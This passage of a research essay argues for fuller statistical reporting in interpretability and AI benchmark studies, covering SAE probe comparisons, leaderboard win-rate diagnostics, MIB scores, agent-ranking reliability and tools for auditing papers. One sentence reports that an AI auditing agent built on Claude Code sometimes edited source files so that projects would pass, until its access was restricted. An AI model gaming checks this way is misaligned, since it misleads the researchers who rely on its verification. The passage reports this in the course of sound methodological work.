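> We compared SAE probes with logistic regression on 24 tasks in four families, which we fixed before training any probes. Each effect averages three runs with different training samples, scored on the same 500 test items, and has a standard error of 2.0 points. All runs use one SAE. The mean effect is +0.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to +2.2), which rules out an average gain of 3 points, the smallest we had decided would justify using an SAE. The true effect varies between tasks with a τ of 3.4 points (2.3 to 5.1). On a new task from the same mix of families, we expect a true effect between −6.7 and +7.7 points. Family explains most of this variation (residual τ 1.2, interval 0 to 2.7). SAE probes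 gained 5.0 points on social media posts (3.0 to 7.0) and lost 4.0 on legal documents (2.0 to 6.0). When we leave out one family at a time, the mean ranges from −1.0 to +2.0. We also tried text length and class balance as moderators and dropped them because neither explained the remaining variation. We have not tested the social media result on new tasks. The supplement contains a forest plot and the score for every item.

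The one-line version would lead someone who screens social media posts to ignore SAE probes, even though that person has good reason to test them. The full version also lets readers who disagree with the analysis redo it. For example, someone interested in new families could treat the four family means as the data. The 95% interval for the mean would then run from −5.4 to +6.4, which no longer rules out a useful average gain.

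### Win rates, effect sizes and breakdown points

Claims of success need the same detail. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined what it means for a model to rank first on a leaderboard. Papers often call such a model "state of the art", although a higher mean does not show that it wins on most tasks or by a meaningful margin. Oh took pairs of models, called the one with the better mean the winner, and applied three tests:

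| Diagnostic | Calculation | The comparison fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks | 0.2 or less |
| Win rate | Share of tasks on which the winner does better | 60% or less |
| Breakdown point | Smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the ranking | 20% or less |

Oh applied them to the top models (up to 20) on each of ten public leaderboards for language, speech, vision-language, video generation, tabular data and time series. Three of the ten are parts of one benchmark, and two score the same forecasts in different ways. The share of pairwise comparisons that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on MMLU, a language-model exam with 57 subjects, to 75% on time-series forecasting scored by squared error. The share across all 1,702 comparisons was about 52%. On MMLU, failures were most common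 near the top of the ranking: 53% of comparisons among the best ten models failed, compared with 20% among the best 60.

Oh acknowledges that the diagnostics do not show why a comparison fails. A low win rate could mean that the tasks conflict, so that a model good at some is bad at others, or that the model is not much better than the one it is compared with. For example, the invented split and noisy benchmarks from the start of this report both have a win rate of 50% and an effect size of zero. The diagnostics are therefore a useful addition to the list above but cannot replace it.

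Oh also argues that adding tasks does not fix the problem, because the failure rate on MMLU rose from 30% with seven subjects to 39% with all 57. But the failure rate can rise even if the rankings become more accurate, because the effect-size test gets harder to pass as tasks are added. With few tasks, luck alone often produces a large effect size. Two equally good models would pass the test about 60% of the time with seven independent tasks but only about 13% of the time with 57.

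### How much MIB and other benchmarks publish

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is one of the main shared benchmarks for interpretability methods. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. Researchers replace the features the method selects with their values from a different input. The score is the percentage of cases in which the output changes as it should if those features hold the quantity.

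*MIB* reports separate scores for each task, model and quantity, so readers can calculate the effect of selecting SAE features instead of ordinary activation dimensions in each case. The selection procedure is the same for both, and the scores are averages over layers.

| Quantity | Effect on Gemma-2 2B (points) | Effect on Llama-3.1 8B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions: answer | −12 | −11 |
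| Science questions: position of the answer | −9 | −14 |
| Simple multiple choice: answer | −11 | −6 |
| Simple multiple choice: position of the answer | −12 | −8 |
| Addition: carried digit | 0 | −9 |

The mean is −9.2 points, so SAEs did clearly worse here. Mueller and colleagues mention one exception on another task, where SAE features isolated a city's continent better in Gemma-2. They also call SAEs "high-variance" because SAE scores are sometimes close to those of the best methods and sometimes close to those of the worst.

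Readers cannot check how much of that variance is real, because the tables have no standard errors. The ten effects have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If each had a standard error of 2 points, τ would be about 3.4, but with a standard error of 4 it would be zero. Either standard error is possible. A score of 80% on the simple multiple-choice task, which has only 50 questions in each test set, has a standard error of 5.7 points, and pairing and averaging over layers reduce the error by an unknown amount.

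The other track tests methods for finding a circuit, the small part of a model that produces a given behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on this track. One measure is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best. Nikankin and colleagues' new way of selecting connections has scores on nine of the 11 combinations of task and model. Compared with the baseline that did best on average in MIB, it was better by 0.01 on three, equal on three and worse by 0.01 on two. On the ninth, multiple choice with Llama, it was worse by 0.31, scoring 0.45 against the baseline's 0.14.

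The new method is therefore 0.033 worse on average, but 0.001 better if we leave out that one result. By Oh's tests, the baseline's lead passes on effect size (0.32) but fails on win rate (33%) and breakdown point (11%). The outlier comes from the test set with 50 questions, so it could be noise. It could also arise because the circuit favours correct answers more strongly than the full model does, which this measure penalises. The benchmark's second measure rewards this, and by that measure the new method beat the baseline on the same task, 1.22 to 1.05.

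Many cells in the competition's tables are empty. The ensemble method that did best on the second measure has results for only three combinations, so its average can't be compared with that of a method tested on all 11. Researchers could fill some gaps, since the training data, validation data and one test set are public. A second test set is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. The leaderboard's operators could still publish standard errors for the private set without revealing its questions.

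Other interpretability studies publish different parts of the list, none of which takes much space. The SAE probing study printed scores for each of the 46 datasets in its pooling comparison. AuditBench reports how many runs it used but mostly averages over models, so we could not estimate τ across its 56 models. Pando gives confidence intervals. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of how well methods recover known circuits, lists the 30 seeds it used and reports that it tested on 100 held-out prompts and allowed up to 30 minutes per instance.

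### Choosing what to add to the next benchmark

Published variance estimates also help designers decide what to add. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied this for leaderboards of AI agents. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The study's main data are 29,923 task attempts from nine benchmarks, made by 54 models in 13 scaffolds.

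They define the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + error),

where σ_M² is the variance of the models' true overall ability. The error has several parts, and each shrinks only when designers add the right thing:

| Source of error | More tasks per benchmark | More benchmarks | More scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some models suit particular tasks | Falls | Falls | No change |
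| Some models suit particular benchmarks | No change | Falls | No change |
| Some models suit particular scaffolds | No change | No change | Falls |
| Some models suit a scaffold only on certain benchmarks | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Remaining noise | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A benchmark with two scaffolds would still have all the error in the third row even if it had unlimited tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a single benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. But the same benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), because the scaffold is then part of what they rank.

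Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost 83% less, or $8,144, and give a reliability of about 0.71.

The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the estimated agreement between rankings from different scaffolds is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Reliability is a proportion, like I-squared, so it falls when models are closer in ability, even if the measurements are equally precise. The argument that more tasks reduce only some kinds of error does not depend on these estimates.

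For a benchmark that compares an SAE method with a baseline, a simplified version is

SE² = τ_F²/F + τ_T²/T + τ_S²/S + v/E,

where SE is the standard error of the mean effect, F is the number of task families, T the total number of tasks, S the number of separately trained SAEs and E the number of evaluations. The numerators are the variances of the effect between families, between tasks within a family and between SAEs, and the noise variance of one evaluation. Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 4, 6, 3 and 5 points.

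| Design | Evaluations | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 families of 20 tasks, one SAE | 60 | 3.9 |
| 3 families of 200 tasks, one SAE | 600 | 3.8 |
| 12 families of 5 tasks, one SAE | 60 | 3.4 |
| 12 families of 5 tasks, four SAEs tested on 15 tasks each | 60 | 2.1 |

Using ten times as many tasks barely reduces the error, while the last design nearly halves it with the original number of evaluations. But that design requires training three more SAEs and writing tasks for nine more families. It is also worse for studying single tasks, because each task is evaluated on only one SAE.

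### Auditing papers and their code

Even a complete table of results can come from faulty code. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a system to check interpretability research after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed.

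Their proposal has three parts. The first is an online platform where researchers post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished work, which now tend to get lost in forum threads and private messages. The second is a set of guidelines based on those discussions and open to revision. Early examples include testing methods on random models and reporting a method's failures as well as its favourable cases. The third is a system that records which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, and warns readers when one of them turns out to be false. Such a system could have alerted people who had used AuditBench's original results when its developers found the faulty training data.

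The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not recruited any yet. Checking other people's work also brings little career reward. The researchers hope public portfolios of reviews would help, but this is untested. Reporting guidelines seem easier to start with, because a conference or journal can adopt them without a new platform. Biologists took a similar approach in 2001 with MIAME, a minimum standard for reporting experiments that measure gene activity.

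AI agents may be able to do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It reads an interpretability project, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people.

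More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The most common consistency failure was missing statistical significance. The system found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had missed. Its results matched the experts' on more than 80% of checks, compared with about 45% on average for versions that could not run the code. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average. The system usually took less than half an hour for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people.

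These failure rates probably overstate how often interpretability research is wrong. Some checks concern minor matters such as repeated code, and a project counts as failing if it fails any one check. Bai and colleagues ran the system three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which makes false alarms more likely. Only one expert, drawn from the paper's own authors, reviewed each project. In early tests, the system sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, and the team had to restrict its access.

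A checker also needs standard errors to tell sampling error from a failed replication. An AI-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the project was wrong not to disclose this. But if this is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 of them is about 0.13, so the difference of 0.06 is well within sampling error.

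### Objections to fuller reporting

Most of the list needs no new runs, because the scores already exist when researchers calculate the mean. For the 113 datasets in the SAE study, one score per test item for one method and one baseline would be about 440,000 numbers, which fit in a file of a few megabytes. Extra seeds require more compute, but researchers can rerun a sample of tasks and pool the variance. The savings that Hardy and colleagues project suggest that many evaluations could free up that compute by running fewer tasks.

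An abstract can give the mean for readers who want one number and add the range in a few more words, as in "+0.5 points on average, and probably between −7 and +8 on a new task". Oh accepts that a mean helps people find good models, but points out that someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its average MMLU score may get a model that is weak at chemistry.

Some of the gains in a long table will be due to luck, and someone will probably invent an explanation for them afterwards. This is the most serious objection to publishing long tables. But if a table is withheld, its authors can still search it, and readers can't see how many results the authors had to choose from. Naming families and moderators in advance, as in preregistration, lets readers tell a prediction from a later idea. Benchmarks with two test sets, like MIB, could also publish every score on the public set for people to explore,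 then test the resulting ideas once on the private set. This would catch explanations that depend on the luck of particular test items, but an explanation of why some tasks differ from others would still need to be tested on new tasks.
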